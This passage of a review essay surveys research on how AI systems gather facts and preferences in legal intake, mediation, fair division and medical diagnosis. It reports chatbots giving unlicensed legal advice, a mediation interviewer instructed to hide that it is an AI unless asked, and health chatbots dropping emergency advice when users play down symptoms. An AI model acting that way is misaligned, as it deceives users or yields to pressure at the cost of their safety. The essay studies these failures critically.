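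FETCH's results on domestic violence are consistent with the idea that a wrong first category misdirects later questions, but the intake studies don't test this directly. One person asks how to separate from a partner after many disagreements, which looks like an ordinary divorce. Questions about property and children would fit that category but wouldn't reveal that the partner has cut off her access to their bank account.

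Some systems link facts to rules explicitly. In *Intelligent Legal Assistant*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2025) extracted a network of facts and legal rules from past cases. Their system first asks for the user's location, since the law depends on it. It then finds the part of the network that matches the user's question, predicts which connected facts are missing, and asks about them with a list of possible answers. A hundred users rated its accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o, but users' ratings can't show whether the answers were legally correct. If the system starts in the wrong part of the network, it will also ask about facts that matter to a different rule.

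One way to reduce this risk is to consider several categories and first ask the question that best separates them, as in the method that compares candidate programs. "Where were you when it happened?" would be a good first question about the knee. But choosing questions by information gain can neglect rare possibilities. If one applicant in 20 is a victim of abuse, a question about it yields at most 0.29 bits on average, but it can still be well worth asking because overlooking abuse can put someone in danger. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest adding fixed sets of screening questions for certain types of case, and they cite experts who recommend asking about domestic violence in all family law intake.

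### When asking leads to advice

In the United States, state laws on the unauthorized practice of law limit the legal help that anyone without a law license may give. Their scope varies, but in general anyone may provide information about the law, while only a lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. For example, a chatbot may explain how much notice landlords have to give, but telling a tenant that the notice she received is invalid could count as practicing law.

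This limit is awkward for elicitation, because the usual reason to ask a client for facts is to apply the law to them. The Missouri system and FETCH largely avoid the problem by using the answers to decide on a referral. The Missouri model still gave advice at first, such as suggesting that the tenant work things out with the landlord. The researchers had to tell it to determine only whether the tenant qualified.

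General-purpose chatbots often go further. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026. They drew on 65 court cases about nonlawyers who had given legal help in areas such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. For each case, they described the client's situation in the first person and made three requests for the kind of help that the court had reserved for lawyers.

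Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4% contained such help. The rate in everyday use may be quite different, because the researchers wrote every request to elicit it. The figure is also approximate, because a language model labeled the responses, and its labels matched those of the two human labelers less closely than the humans' labels matched each other.

Newer chatbots gave significantly more legal advice. They also seemed to refer people to lawyers or legal aid less often, but that trend could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Referrals became rarer as conversations went on, with a median drop of 12.6 percentage points between a chatbot's first and second responses. Systems that ask questions give their advice at the end of a conversation, so if they mention a lawyer only at the start, the client may have forgotten by the time she gets an answer she might act on.

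Four attorneys then reviewed ten conversations each. They found that chatbots hadn't asked for facts needed for a sound analysis. In a car accident case, for example, chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries. A personal injury attorney noted that clients tend to focus on broken bones or whatever seems most serious to them, so a lawyer has to ask about the rest. But an immigration attorney objected when a chatbot asked for details such as whether the user had overstayed a visa, because the conversation lacked the confidentiality protections of a talk with a lawyer.

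Escher and colleagues argue that authorities should enforce the existing rules against chatbots. Critics reply that many people can't afford a lawyer and that the rules also protect lawyers from competition. The audit itself cites research in which lawyers filed complaints more often than consumers did, and most enforcement officials reported few serious injuries to consumers in a given year. The attorneys' review doesn't settle the dispute, because it didn't compare people who used a chatbot with people who had no help at all. Poor questioning is a problem whichever side is right, and if states let chatbots give legal advice, more people will depend on the questions chatbots ask.

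Whether the rules apply to software is also unsettled. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool rather than a person and therefore can't practice law.

Helping someone write their own account can raise similar objections. In *In With the Old*, Lauritsen and Westermann (2025) propose a chatbot that helps people applying for a court order against domestic violence describe what happened to them. They expect that opponents might call this unauthorized practice or even "coaching the witness". The second objection is partly about the wording of the questions. "Did he threaten to kill you?" suggests an answer that "What did he say?" doesn't, and a frightened applicant might agree with the suggestion. The wording of a question can shape a person's account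 of the facts, just as it can shape a preference. The other side could use that influence to discredit the applicant in court.

### What the client is trying to achieve

*LexPilot*, the Missouri pilot and the FETCH study all test whether a system can gather facts, but they provide little evidence about whether it can find out what a client wants.

Zhang and colleagues take each plaintiff's claims from the judgment and ask a model to predict whether the court upheld them. The correct answer doesn't depend on what the plaintiff cares about. The farmer who lost his cornstalks might win 4,500 yuan but prefer to end the feud before he loses more crops, so a model that predicted the verdict perfectly could still advise him badly. If he wanted to weigh a lawsuit against a quiet settlement, he would also need the odds of winning, but the benchmark requires only a verdict.

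The FETCH study's rubric for good questions treats asking what kind of relief someone wants as irrelevant. This makes sense if the answer doesn't affect the choice of lawyer, and staff had complained about such questions. But sometimes it does. Someone with a threatening housemate might want a court order to keep him away, or she might want to get out of the lease and move, and she might need a different lawyer for each.

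The attorneys in the chatbot audit come closest to discussing clients' aims. When users asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested filing for bankruptcy, which would halt it. An attorney objected that a lawyer first needs to understand the owner's finances, the alternatives to foreclosure and whether a delay would help. A delay might give the owner time to sell the house for a higher price. An owner who wants to stay and one who wants to save as much money as possible could ask the same question and need different advice. The audit didn't measure how often chatbots find out which the owner wants, or whether she would still want to stay if she knew the cost.

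## Law: what each side wants from a settlement

Both sides of a dispute have to agree to a settlement, so whoever helps them reach one needs to know what each side wants and would trade. If one neighbor mainly wants an apology and the other mainly wants to avoid paying, both can get what they care about most. But each has a reason to hide their priorities, because an opponent who knows how badly someone wants an apology can demand more in return.

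Mediators help the sides reach an agreement but can't impose one. Many first talk to each side privately. But *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34% skipped any substantive preparation of this kind in civil cases and 61% in family cases.

Early work with language models dealt more with tone than with what each side wanted. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) uses GPT-4 to offer people calmer versions of their angry messages. In one example, it changes a demand to fix a leak or go to court into a hope for a solution before anyone considers legal action. The new version is more polite but shows less clearly how far the sender was prepared to go.

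### An interview before the talks

Bergen and Kraus built a system that interviews one side in eight phases:

1. introductions
2. preferences and boundaries
3. priorities and trade-offs
4. the other side's point of view
5. emotions and how the person handles conflict
6. how prepared the person feels
7. principles and the relationship with the other side
8. closing.

One instance of GPT-4o conducts the interview. Another rates the person on 11 scales, such as how important each issue is to them and how frustrated they sound. A third reviews every message before the person sees it and rejects messages that ask more than one question, repeat an earlier question or skip an issue. A fourth writes a one-page report for a human mediator, ranking the person's preferences and separating firm demands from flexible ones.

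The interviewer has instructions to only ask questions and avoid suggesting outcomes, which should leave the choice with the person, but it doesn't always comply. In the published extract, a user doesn't want to dust or vacuum, and the model advises pairing this refusal with a chore they are willing to do. Neither of its two replies contains a question.

In the first study, 38 students each played one of three roommates who disagreed about chores, quiet hours and guests. They spent 8 to 10 minutes with either the AI system or a professional mediator. In the second study, 22 students used a version of the AI system that was told to praise less and challenge vague answers. The table shows ratings from before and after the interview, on a scale from 1 to 5.

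| | First AI version | Human mediators | Revised AI version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | 20 | 18 | 22 |
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47 | 3.09 → 3.73 | 3.00 → 3.41 (not significant) |
| Confidence in a good outcome for all | 3.27 → 4.07 | 3.18 → 3.91 | 3.68 → 4.09 (not significant) |
| Confidence in negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87 (not significant) | 2.91 → 3.82 | 3.68 → 4.41 |
| Messages that affirmed the student's views | 36.6% | 18.9% | 16.8% |
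| Average change in the issues' importance | +0.20 | −0.36 | Not reported |

The first AI version did about as well as the mediators on trust and confidence. It predicted students' ratings with a typical error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.95 for the mediators. But only three of the model's 11 scales cover the importance of the disputed issues, so some of this advantage may come from better guesses about mood.

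Bergen and Kraus suspect that the frequent affirmation made students less willing to compromise, because students rated the issues as more important after talking to the AI and less important after talking to a mediator. But a student who realized during the interview how much she needs quiet before exams would also give a higher rating. The revised version affirmed students less often, and the reviewing model flagged 22.2% of its messages, up from 2.6%. Without importance ratings for the second study, it's unclear whether the revision made any students more willing to compromise.

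No negotiation followed either study, so the studies can't show whether the interviews lead to better settlements. Consent is also a problem, because the interviewer has instructions to introduce itself as a mediator and to admit to being an AI only if asked. In a real dispute, people should know that the interviewer is an AI before they reveal what they would settle for.

### A hundred points, before and after

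A student can rate all three issues 5 out of 5, which doesn't show what she would give up. Dividing a fixed number of points forces a trade-off. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played an online seller in a dispute with a buyer. GPT-4o played the buyer, who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Before the talks, each seller divided 100 points among four aims. On average, sellers gave 38.9 points to avoiding a refund, 30.3 to getting the buyer's negative review removed, 15.7 to keeping their own review of the buyer, and 15.1 to receiving an apology.

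After the dispute, the sellers divided their points again. The average rank correlation between the two answers was 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For one person with four aims, a correlation of 0.6 could mean that the first and second aims swapped places, as did the third and fourth. An average of 0.58 could also come from many sellers who kept the same order and a few who nearly reversed it.

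The researchers compared an AI mediator, inexperienced human mediators recruited online, and no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see each side's points. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. When the two sides' priorities differed more, which leaves more room for trades, disputes mediated by the AI tended to end with a higher combined score than those mediated by humans, though this result was borderline (p = 0.056). But the score used the points that sellers gave before the talks, so if their priorities changed, a high score shows that the deal fitted what they wanted at the start, but not necessarily what they wanted by the end.

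The AI mediator also reduced the negative emotion in sellers' messages, as rated by another model. It didn't significantly reduce the share of disputes that ended with someone walking away, which was 47% with the AI, 58% with human mediators and 54% with no mediator.

### What a changed answer does to a settlement

The Adjusted Winner procedure, which Steven Brams and Alan Taylor developed for dividing property and settling disputes, computes a settlement from the points each side gives the items. Each side privately divides 100 points among the items, and each item first goes to the side that gave it more. The side with the higher total then hands over items, or parts of them, until the totals are equal, starting with the item for which its own points are lowest relative to the other side's.

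Suppose A and her former husband B give these points:

| | House | Pension | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 10 |

A first gets the house and the car, worth 70 points to her, and B gets the pension, worth 50 to him. A's points are 1.25 times B's for the house and twice B's for the car, so she gives up part of the house. If she keeps a share $p$ of it, the totals are equal when

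$$20 + 50p = 50 + 40(1 - p)$$

This gives $p = 7/9$. A keeps the car and 77.8% of the house, B gets the pension and the rest of the house, and each side has 58.9 points.

Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues (2015) prove in *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that always gives both sides equal points, splits at most one item and leaves no way to improve one side's share without hurting the other's. It also guarantees each side at least 50 of its own points, because splitting every item in half would give each side 50 and the procedure finds the highest score that both can have.

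But the guarantee applies to the points people declare. If A's points later become 30 for the house, 50 for the pension and 20 for the car, the same share is worth only 43.3 to her and B's is worth 56.7, so she would rather swap, even though she answered honestly. Only her first and second priorities traded places, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5 between her old and new rankings, not far below the sellers' average.

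### Learning or noise?

If A learned something during the talks, such as how much the mortgage costs or how little she would have to live on in retirement, her later points are better. But her first points may instead have been a rough guess that would have come out differently on another day, and her later ones could be just as rough.

Some of the change in the sellers' answers is probably noise. In the kidney surveys, people changed their answers about hard pairs without any negotiation in between. The sellers' two least important aims were only 0.6 points apart on average, so a tiny change could reverse the order in which many sellers ranked them. Sellers entered their points twice before the dispute, once in a survey and once on the negotiation platform. Comparing the two entries would have given an estimate of the noise, but Hale and Gratch don't report how closely the entries matched.

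There are also signs of learning. In one published dialogue, a seller says she would "absolutely give a full refund" if the buyer returned the jersey. The points question covered how much she wanted to avoid a refund but didn't mention a return. Her trade-offs may have been stable, and the talks only clarified what a refund would involve. The talks could also have helped form her preference, making it a constructed preference, or sellers may have decided afterwards that what they got was what mattered.

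The right response depends on the explanation. A mediator who thinks A learned something should rerun the procedure with her new points. If both answers are equally noisy, their average is a better estimate than either one. B's points stay the same in each case:

| A's points for house, pension and car | A receives | Worth to A if her first answer was right | Worth to A if her second was right | Worth to B |
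| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answer: 50, 30, 20 | Car and 77.8% of the house | 58.9 | 43.3 | 58.9 |
| Second answer: 30, 50, 20 | Car and 70% of the pension | 41.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| Average: 40, 40, 20 | Car and 87.5% of the house | 63.8 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Always following the latest answer is therefore risky. A loses 17.9 points if her first answer was right and the second replaces it, but only 11.7 if the second was right and the first is kept.

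A mediator can help tell the two apart by asking A whether she prefers the house or the pension and the car together. NYU's *Adjusted Winner*, a website about the procedure, suggests checking whether packages worth 50 points feel like half of the total. A's first answer gives the two packages equal value, while her second gives the pension and the car 70 points and the house 30. A clear preference for the pension and the car would therefore support the second answer. As in the trial-or-settle calculation, the question is worth asking because the answer could change the decision. The mediator can also ask what changed her mind, since new information, such as a pension statement, is a better reason to reopen the settlement than a passing mood.

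B may object to reopening it, because his share falls from 58.9 to 55 points under either alternative. He may also suspect that A's change of mind is tactical.

### Answers meant to win

B's suspicion would be reasonable, because the averaged points in the table give A a better result than her first answer does, whichever answer was right. A gets a larger share of the house because she appears to want it less.

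If she knew B's exact points, she could do better still. Suppose her first answer was honest, but she instead declares 41 for the house, 48 for the pension and 11 for the car. She still outbids B on the house and the car, but she appears to value them less, so she has to hand over only 2.5% of the house. Her true score rises from 58.9 to 68.8, while B's falls to 51.

Lying can backfire. If B's points are actually 42, 48 and 10, A loses the house and gets the car and 82% of the pension, which are worth 44.7 points to her. She would have received 58 points if she had told the truth. A is guaranteed at least 50 points whatever B declares, but only if she declares her own points honestly.

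According to NYU's site, manipulation isn't a serious practical problem because people rarely know the other side's exact points, although divorcing couples can often estimate each other's points rather accurately. An AI assistant working for A could make manipulation easier by calculating her best lie in a moment. A system that interviews both sides privately would hold the information each side needs to exploit the other. It could reveal some of that information just by suggesting a trade that makes sense only if B cares little about the car.

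Aziz and colleagues show that when both sides know each other's preferences and misstate their own, each still gets at least half of the total value, measured by its true preferences, as long as neither can gain by changing its declared points. Their combined score is also at least three quarters of what honest declarations would have produced, provided that one side may choose the order of tied items. Real couples have less information than these results assume. Schneider and Krämer ran experiments with closely related procedures and concluded, in *The Limitations of Fair Division*, that the procedures have limited applicability.

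The jersey experiment may have encouraged strategic answers too. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 that depended on achieving the aims they had given the most points. A seller who understood this in advance could have put all 100 points on keeping her own review, conceded everything else and earned the full bonus. If some sellers shifted points toward easy aims and then answered honestly, this would also have lowered the correlation.

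### Fear and unequal power

People also misstate their wishes out of fear. Suppose A still wants the house most, but B has threatened her and she doesn't dare ask for it. She declares 20 points for the house, 40 for the pension and 40 for the car. The procedure gives her the car and 55.6% of the pension, and both sides appear to have 62.2 points. By the declared values, both do better than they would have if A had answered honestly, but by her true values A gets only 36.7 points.

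The calculation can't detect this, because it uses only the declared points. More questions about trade-offs may not help, since A has the same reason to answer them falsely. A private interview gives her a chance to mention the threats, but the eight phases of the pre-mediation system don't include a check for them. The revised version also pushes people to consider the other side's view, which is useful in a quarrel over vacuuming but could lead a victim of abuse to make concessions that put her in danger.

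Human mediators can put pressure on people too. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) turned 972 real Chinese mediation cases from published books into dialogues for *ProMediConv* and labeled the mediators' strategies, which include appealing to morality, bringing in friends to help, and playing down blame. In one example, a mediator tells a Mr. Wu that "there's no need to dwell on who's right or wrong" between a young couple. This might end a petty argument, but it would be terrible advice if one of them had hit the other. *ProMediConv* scores AI mediators partly on whether the dispute is resolved and how far the parties' attitudes shift, so someone who gives in out of fear could count as a success on both measures.

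Power can also be unequal without threats. *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (Zulauf and Wagner, 2023) had people negotiate as a chocolate manufacturer and a large retailer, with one side having more power over certain issues. A version of Adjusted Winner then revised their deal only if both sides would gain. The procedure improved the results considerably, but the stronger side was likely to gain the most. Starting from the existing deal protects both sides from a loss, but it also preserves any advantage the stronger side has already won. The researchers assigned each side's values, so the experiment did not test what happens when a weaker party is afraid to state hers.

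### People nobody asks

Adjusted Winner is designed for two parties, but the cases collected by Wei and colleagues involve 3.5 on average, and a settlement may also affect people who take no part in it. In one of NYU's examples, a hypothetical divorce, the parents, Carol and Bob, divide their points among alimony, the house and sole custody of their son, John. Carol gives custody 65 points and Bob gives it 25. Carol wins custody, Bob wins on alimony and gets 60% of the house, and each ends up with 69 points. John's wishes and welfare affect the result only as far as his parents consider them when assigning points.

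The example also shows how a parent could use a child to bargain. Suppose Bob knows Carol's points and pretends to want custody almost as much as she does, declaring 64 for custody, 26 for alimony and 10 for the house. He then gets his way on alimony and receives the whole house and 22% of custody. His true score rises from 69 to 80.6, while Carol's falls to 50.4. The procedure now splits custody, although neither parent asked for that and nobody considered whether it would be good for John.

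Better questions to Bob and Carol wouldn't fully solve this, because parents have only limited authority to trade their son's interests. A court can generally reject a custody arrangement that would harm a child, even if both parents are happy with it. It would be safer to settle custody separately, with someone responsible for finding out what John needs, and use points only for the property. Even then, the items may not be independent. If John will live with Carol, she may need the house more than her points suggest, and a 40% share would give him a home there only if she could afford to buy out the rest.

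## Medicine: when to ask, decide or hand over

A medical system with an incomplete account of a patient can give a diagnosis, ask another question or hand the case over to a clinician. Many tests let the system only decide or decline to decide, so declining covers both cases that one more answer from the patient could settle and cases that need a clinician. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave language models all three options and counted how often they chose each.

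### Three models, the same patients

Yang and Wu took 50 synthetic patients from a diagnostic dataset and showed the models each patient's record with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the evidence, for a total of 200 situations. A partial record might say only that a 32-year-old man is short of breath and wheezes when he exhales. The models had a list of possible illnesses but didn't know how much of the record was missing. A model that chose to ask then saw the questions whose answers were still hidden and picked one. After the answer, it had to diagnose or hand over.

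The table shows the models' first choices. The last column covers only the situations with the full record.

| Model | Diagnose | Ask | Hand over | Ask with nothing left to reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% | 6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% | 2% |

At least two models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Their reasoning settings may explain some of this, since GPT ran with reasoning switched off and the researchers didn't fix a setting for the other two.

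For Qwen, the researchers also ran a version with only two options:

| Result in 200 situations | Diagnose or decline | Diagnose, ask or hand over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the extra options, Qwen made 27 fewer correct diagnoses and only two fewer wrong ones, and the drop of two could easily be chance. Of the 92 cases without a diagnosis, Qwen handed over 67 and requested more information in the other 25, although the record had none left.

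In the paper's counts, wrong diagnoses with full records fell from 9 to 2 out of 50, partly because Qwen made no diagnosis in the 25 cases where it asked a question and got no answer. With incomplete records, where a question could get an answer, wrong diagnoses rose from 23 to 28 out of 150. Qwen was right in 32 of the 37 cases it diagnosed immediately, but in only 46 of the 71 it diagnosed after asking a question. The cases where it asked first were probably harder, since Qwen had judged the evidence insufficient.

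To test whether Qwen's choice of question mattered, Yang and Wu replaced its question with a random one from the same list. Qwen then made 60 diagnoses, 40 correct. With its own questions, it had made six more correct diagnoses and five more wrong ones. Neither the increase in diagnoses nor the increase in correct ones is statistically clear, but the pattern suggests that a well-chosen question can lead a model to diagnose more often without making its diagnoses more reliable.

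### What each mistake costs

Yang and Wu describe the harm from each kind of mistake but don't quantify it. A wrong decision gives the patient an unsupported diagnosis, a useless question prolongs the process, and an unnecessary handover delays care or adds to clinicians' work. The dataset doesn't label the right action for each situation, so it can't show which handovers were unnecessary.

Suppose a wrong diagnosis is $c$ times as bad as a handover, and a correct diagnosis costs nothing. If the model's diagnosis would be wrong with probability $e$, it should diagnose only when

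$$e \cdot c < 1$$

When Qwen made a diagnosis after asking a question, it was wrong 35% of the time. On average, these diagnoses were worth making only if a wrong one is less than about three times as bad as handing the case to a clinician, which might be true for a cold but not for meningitis. Compared with the two-option version, Qwen left 29 more cases undiagnosed and avoided two wrong diagnoses, which is worthwhile only if a wrong diagnosis is more than 14.5 times as bad as a handover.

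A better test of handing over would use cases in which experts have already decided who needs a clinician. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) has such cases for a WhatsApp chatbot that screens people in India for a lung rehabilitation program. Physiotherapists labeled 43 scenarios as enroll, exclude or refer. The chatbot asks one to three clarifying questions. If it still can't explain someone's chest pain or establish the dose of a medicine, it should refer them.

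After the researchers revised the chatbot's instructions, its accuracy rose from 86% to 92%, and unsafe enrollments fell from four to none. But they measured this on the same scenarios that had guided the revision, so the chatbot could do worse with new patients. Several of the researchers work for the organizations that supply the testing tool or run the chatbots.

### Why telling a model to ask can backfire

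This kind of test goes back to *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024), which turned medical exam questions into conversations. A model sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a simulated patient answers its questions from the full record. Without explicit permission to ask, the models always answered at once. When the researchers told them to either ask or answer, their accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% relative to answering immediately from the same details. GPT-3.5 had the following results on the larger set of questions:

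| Condition | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Answers immediately from the first details | 45.6% |
| May ask questions | 42.2% |
| May ask questions, with a confidence check | 50.2% |
| Has the full record from the start | 55.8% |

Even when allowed to ask questions, the models asked none in most cases. Many of their questions were repeats or concerned details that the record didn't contain. When the researchers removed the repeats and rewrote the conversations as ordinary paragraphs, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose to 47.9%. The model had obtained useful facts but used them poorly when they were in a dialogue.

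The best confidence check had the model explain what information was missing and rate its confidence on a five-point scale, then averaged three such ratings. The explanations also improved the questions. In one example, the model noted that the patient hadn't mentioned liver disease, then asked about yellow skin and dark urine. The best version of the system closed about half of the performance gap between having partial and full information.

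### Missing the decisive fact

*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions by information gain, as OPEN does for news articles. It treats related illnesses as partly the same, so a question that separates pneumonia from a heart attack scores higher than one that separates two kinds of pneumonia. On 469 cases with most details hidden, its accuracy was 26.9 percentage points higher than without questions, but only 5.7 points higher than when the same model asked questions without this calculation. Most of the gain therefore came from asking questions at all. This contrasts with the *MediQ* result, perhaps because *MedClarify* used a newer model and required it to name the illness rather than choose from a list, which makes a lucky guess less likely.

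In one published case, a 50-year-old man had felt severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. Without the calculation, the model asked ten questions, mostly about his heart, lungs and blood vessels, and diagnosed a heart problem. With the calculation, it also asked about vomiting, recent alcohol use and whether the pain spread to his back, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

A model can still answer accurately when its questioning is poor. Huang, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) that one mid-sized model answers 60% to 70% of *MediQ* cases correctly without asking anything. Their benchmark groups problems that start with the same information but have different answers, so a model can't get them all right by guessing the most likely answer. It also records whether the facts a model obtained were enough to determine the answer.

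Models often stopped asking questions before they had enough information. In logic problems with two missing facts, they underestimated how much was missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. The medical problems follow decision trees from clinical guidelines and textbooks, in which each finding determines what to ask next. Asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy on these problems even when the model eventually obtained every fact.

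*From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) compared the facts a model requests when making a diagnosis with those it ranks as most useful after reading the whole record without the diagnosis. The study used 181 cases that the model had diagnosed correctly from the full record. The model was right in 33.1% of them after three requests for information and 52.5% after twelve. When given the three facts it had ranked highest, it was right in 73.5%.

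Only 59% of the model's requests produced a new fact, and a quarter repeated information it already had. Choosing from a menu of possible requests didn't improve its accuracy. In 65% of cases, six requests failed to uncover the fact the model later ranked first. Adding this fact to a failed case corrected the diagnosis far more often than adding another fact from the same record. The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Ling acknowledges, because nobody can know before a scan that it will show a tumor.

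These tests at least connect the questions to a result. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead scores a model by how many questions from a reference list it reproduces. A model could score well and still ask the decisive question too late or ignore the answer.

### When members of the public ask

In all of these experiments, the patient's answers came from a record or another model. A study led by the Oxford Internet Institute and published in *Nature Medicine* tested real people. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026), the researchers wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to a brain hemorrhage, and gave them directly to GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R. They also asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong and what to do, either with a chatbot or with whatever they would normally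 use.

| | Models alone | People using a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used chatbots did no better than the control group, who mostly searched the web. The models alone also did poorly, scoring 56.3%, which shows that a system can name the illness and still misjudge how urgently the person needs help.

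The researchers read about 30 of the conversations closely. In two of them, people described symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly told them to go to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot recommended lying down in a dark room. The chatbot could have avoided this mistake by asking how suddenly the headache began and whether the person had ever had one as bad.

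About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users, according to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*. People often left out details they had in front of them. In Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, a GP who co-authored the study says that chatbots also misinterpreted details, and that people often overlooked or forgot the right diagnosis when a chatbot mentioned it.

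People can misread a question too. A patient who fainted for a few seconds might answer no to a question about "loss of consciousness". A conversation can also end too early without either side making an obvious error, because the person leaves after an answer that sounds complete and the model doesn't ask for more. None of this could happen when models read the scenarios directly.

The participants were asking about made-up patients and might have been more careful about their own symptoms. OpenAI told CNA that its current models are much better than the one in the study. The GP answers this kind of objection by saying that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarizes more favorable findings by Cotte and colleagues on a platform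 built for assessing symptoms. The platform reduced patients' uncertainty and led to more appropriate use of care. Such a platform may avoid some of the problems people have with a general chatbot.

Better simulated patients could narrow the gap between tests and real use. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) found that simulated users tend to be easier for chatbots to handle than real ones, which can make chatbots look better than they are. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) makes its simulated patients vaguer about where a symptom is, when it began and what makes it worse. Some offer their own diagnosis instead of describing symptoms, and others hide missing details in long, irrelevant answers.

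Doctors can also supervise real conversations. In a study at one hospital, physicians watched every chat as a Google chatbot took histories from 98 patients. They never had to stop a chat under preset safety rules, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). With only 98 chats, the true rate of stops could still be up to about 3%, and the study had no comparison group.

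### Emergencies

A safe system would tell the man with chest pain to call an ambulance, then ask its questions while he waits. Pancreatitis and a heart attack both need urgent hospital care, so none of his answers should have changed that first step. Asking him ten questions first added delay without improving the decision. The *MedClarify* test scored the diagnosis and didn't penalize a system for delaying urgent care. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* also doesn't distinguish between handing a patient to an ambulance crew and booking an appointment for next week.

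A system that recognizes an emergency also needs to keep its advice consistent when the user plays down the symptoms. Mittal and colleagues tested this with simulated users on two other WhatsApp chatbots. One was a diabetes coach in Kenya that also serves pregnant women. It first told a woman who was bleeding at 18 weeks to seek emergency care. When she suggested that sex had caused the bleeding and said it had stopped, the chatbot agreed that this was usually not a problem. Before it was revised, the coach kept its emergency advice in only two of nine such scenarios. The revised versions did so in all nine.

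New instructions alone didn't fix the chatbot. The software's criteria for an emergency didn't mention pregnancy, so it sent some urgent cases to a slower review by a clinician. Requesting that review also ended the session. In one test, the user's next message, which mentioned "voices telling me to harm the baby", reached an automatic menu instead of the chatbot or a human. The revised software alerts the clinical team, puts the conversation in a queue for a human operator and keeps the concern open. A test that counted only the model's decision to hand over would have recorded a success in both versions, so tests also need to check whether anyone received the patient.

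### When a relative answers

The other chatbot answered questions about children's hearing in South Africa. In one scenario, a mother wrote late at night about a child with an ear infection who now had a bad headache and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of meningitis. She hoped to wait until morning. When she wrote that he was "definitely less bothered by the light now", the chatbot called this "wonderful news".

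Her message contains new clinical information, a change in how he reacts to light, although Mittal and colleagues count it as playing down the symptoms without adding any. The change is far too weak as evidence to rule out meningitis. It's also her interpretation, since she can see only what he does, and she has a reason to hope for the best. Questions to her should be about things she can observe, such as whether he is hard to wake, and they shouldn't delay the trip to hospital. The revised chatbot refused seven times to say that waiting was safe, but it never advised anything more urgent than a clinic or pharmacy "soon".

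When a relative answers for an adult patient, the relative may not know the decisive fact. If the man with pancreatitis had been in too much pain to type, his wife might have answered the question about alcohol without knowing how much he drinks. A system should record that the answer came from her and ask him if he can speak, preferably in private. Even if a relative gets every fact right, those facts don't establish what the patient wants, and the relative may have no authority to decide for him.

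### Why the facts come first

Suppose the person with the "terrible" headache says she would rather stay at home than spend the night in a waiting room. If she has a migraine, that is a reasonable choice between two discomforts. If she may have a brain hemorrhage, staying at home could kill her, and nobody has asked whether she would take that risk to avoid a long wait. A system that recorded "prefers to stay at home" and applied it to both cases would be using her preference about discomfort to decide whether she should risk her life.

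The pregnant woman in Kenya also had understandable reasons to wait. Her partner was at work, and she didn't want to waste the hospital's time. Neither reason affected whether the bleeding was dangerous, but the first version of the chatbot gave way to arguments of this kind as if they did. The revised version took her situation into account by suggesting that she go with a neighbor or take a taxi, without changing its assessment of the danger. She could still refuse to go, but she would know the risk.

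A patient's values can also determine which facts are worth finding, so not every fact has to come first. If a patient would decline surgery whatever a scan showed, there is no point in scanning her to plan an operation. But she can only be confident of that choice if she knows what the scan might find and what surgery could do about it.

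## Medicine: patients' values and treatment recommendations

Two patients with the same diagnosis and test results can be right to choose different treatments because they value different things. Researchers call such decisions preference-sensitive. Cancer of the larynx was an early example. Surgery gave patients a better chance of survival but took away their normal speech. Radiation preserved speech, but only 30% to 40% of patients survived for three years. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, 12 of them firefighters and the rest business executives, and calculated that about 20% would choose radiation to keep their voices.

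Clinicians mostly learn about such values by talking to patients about their hopes and fears. Researchers often want a number as well, so they can combine a patient's values with survival statistics.

### Two ways to put a number on illness

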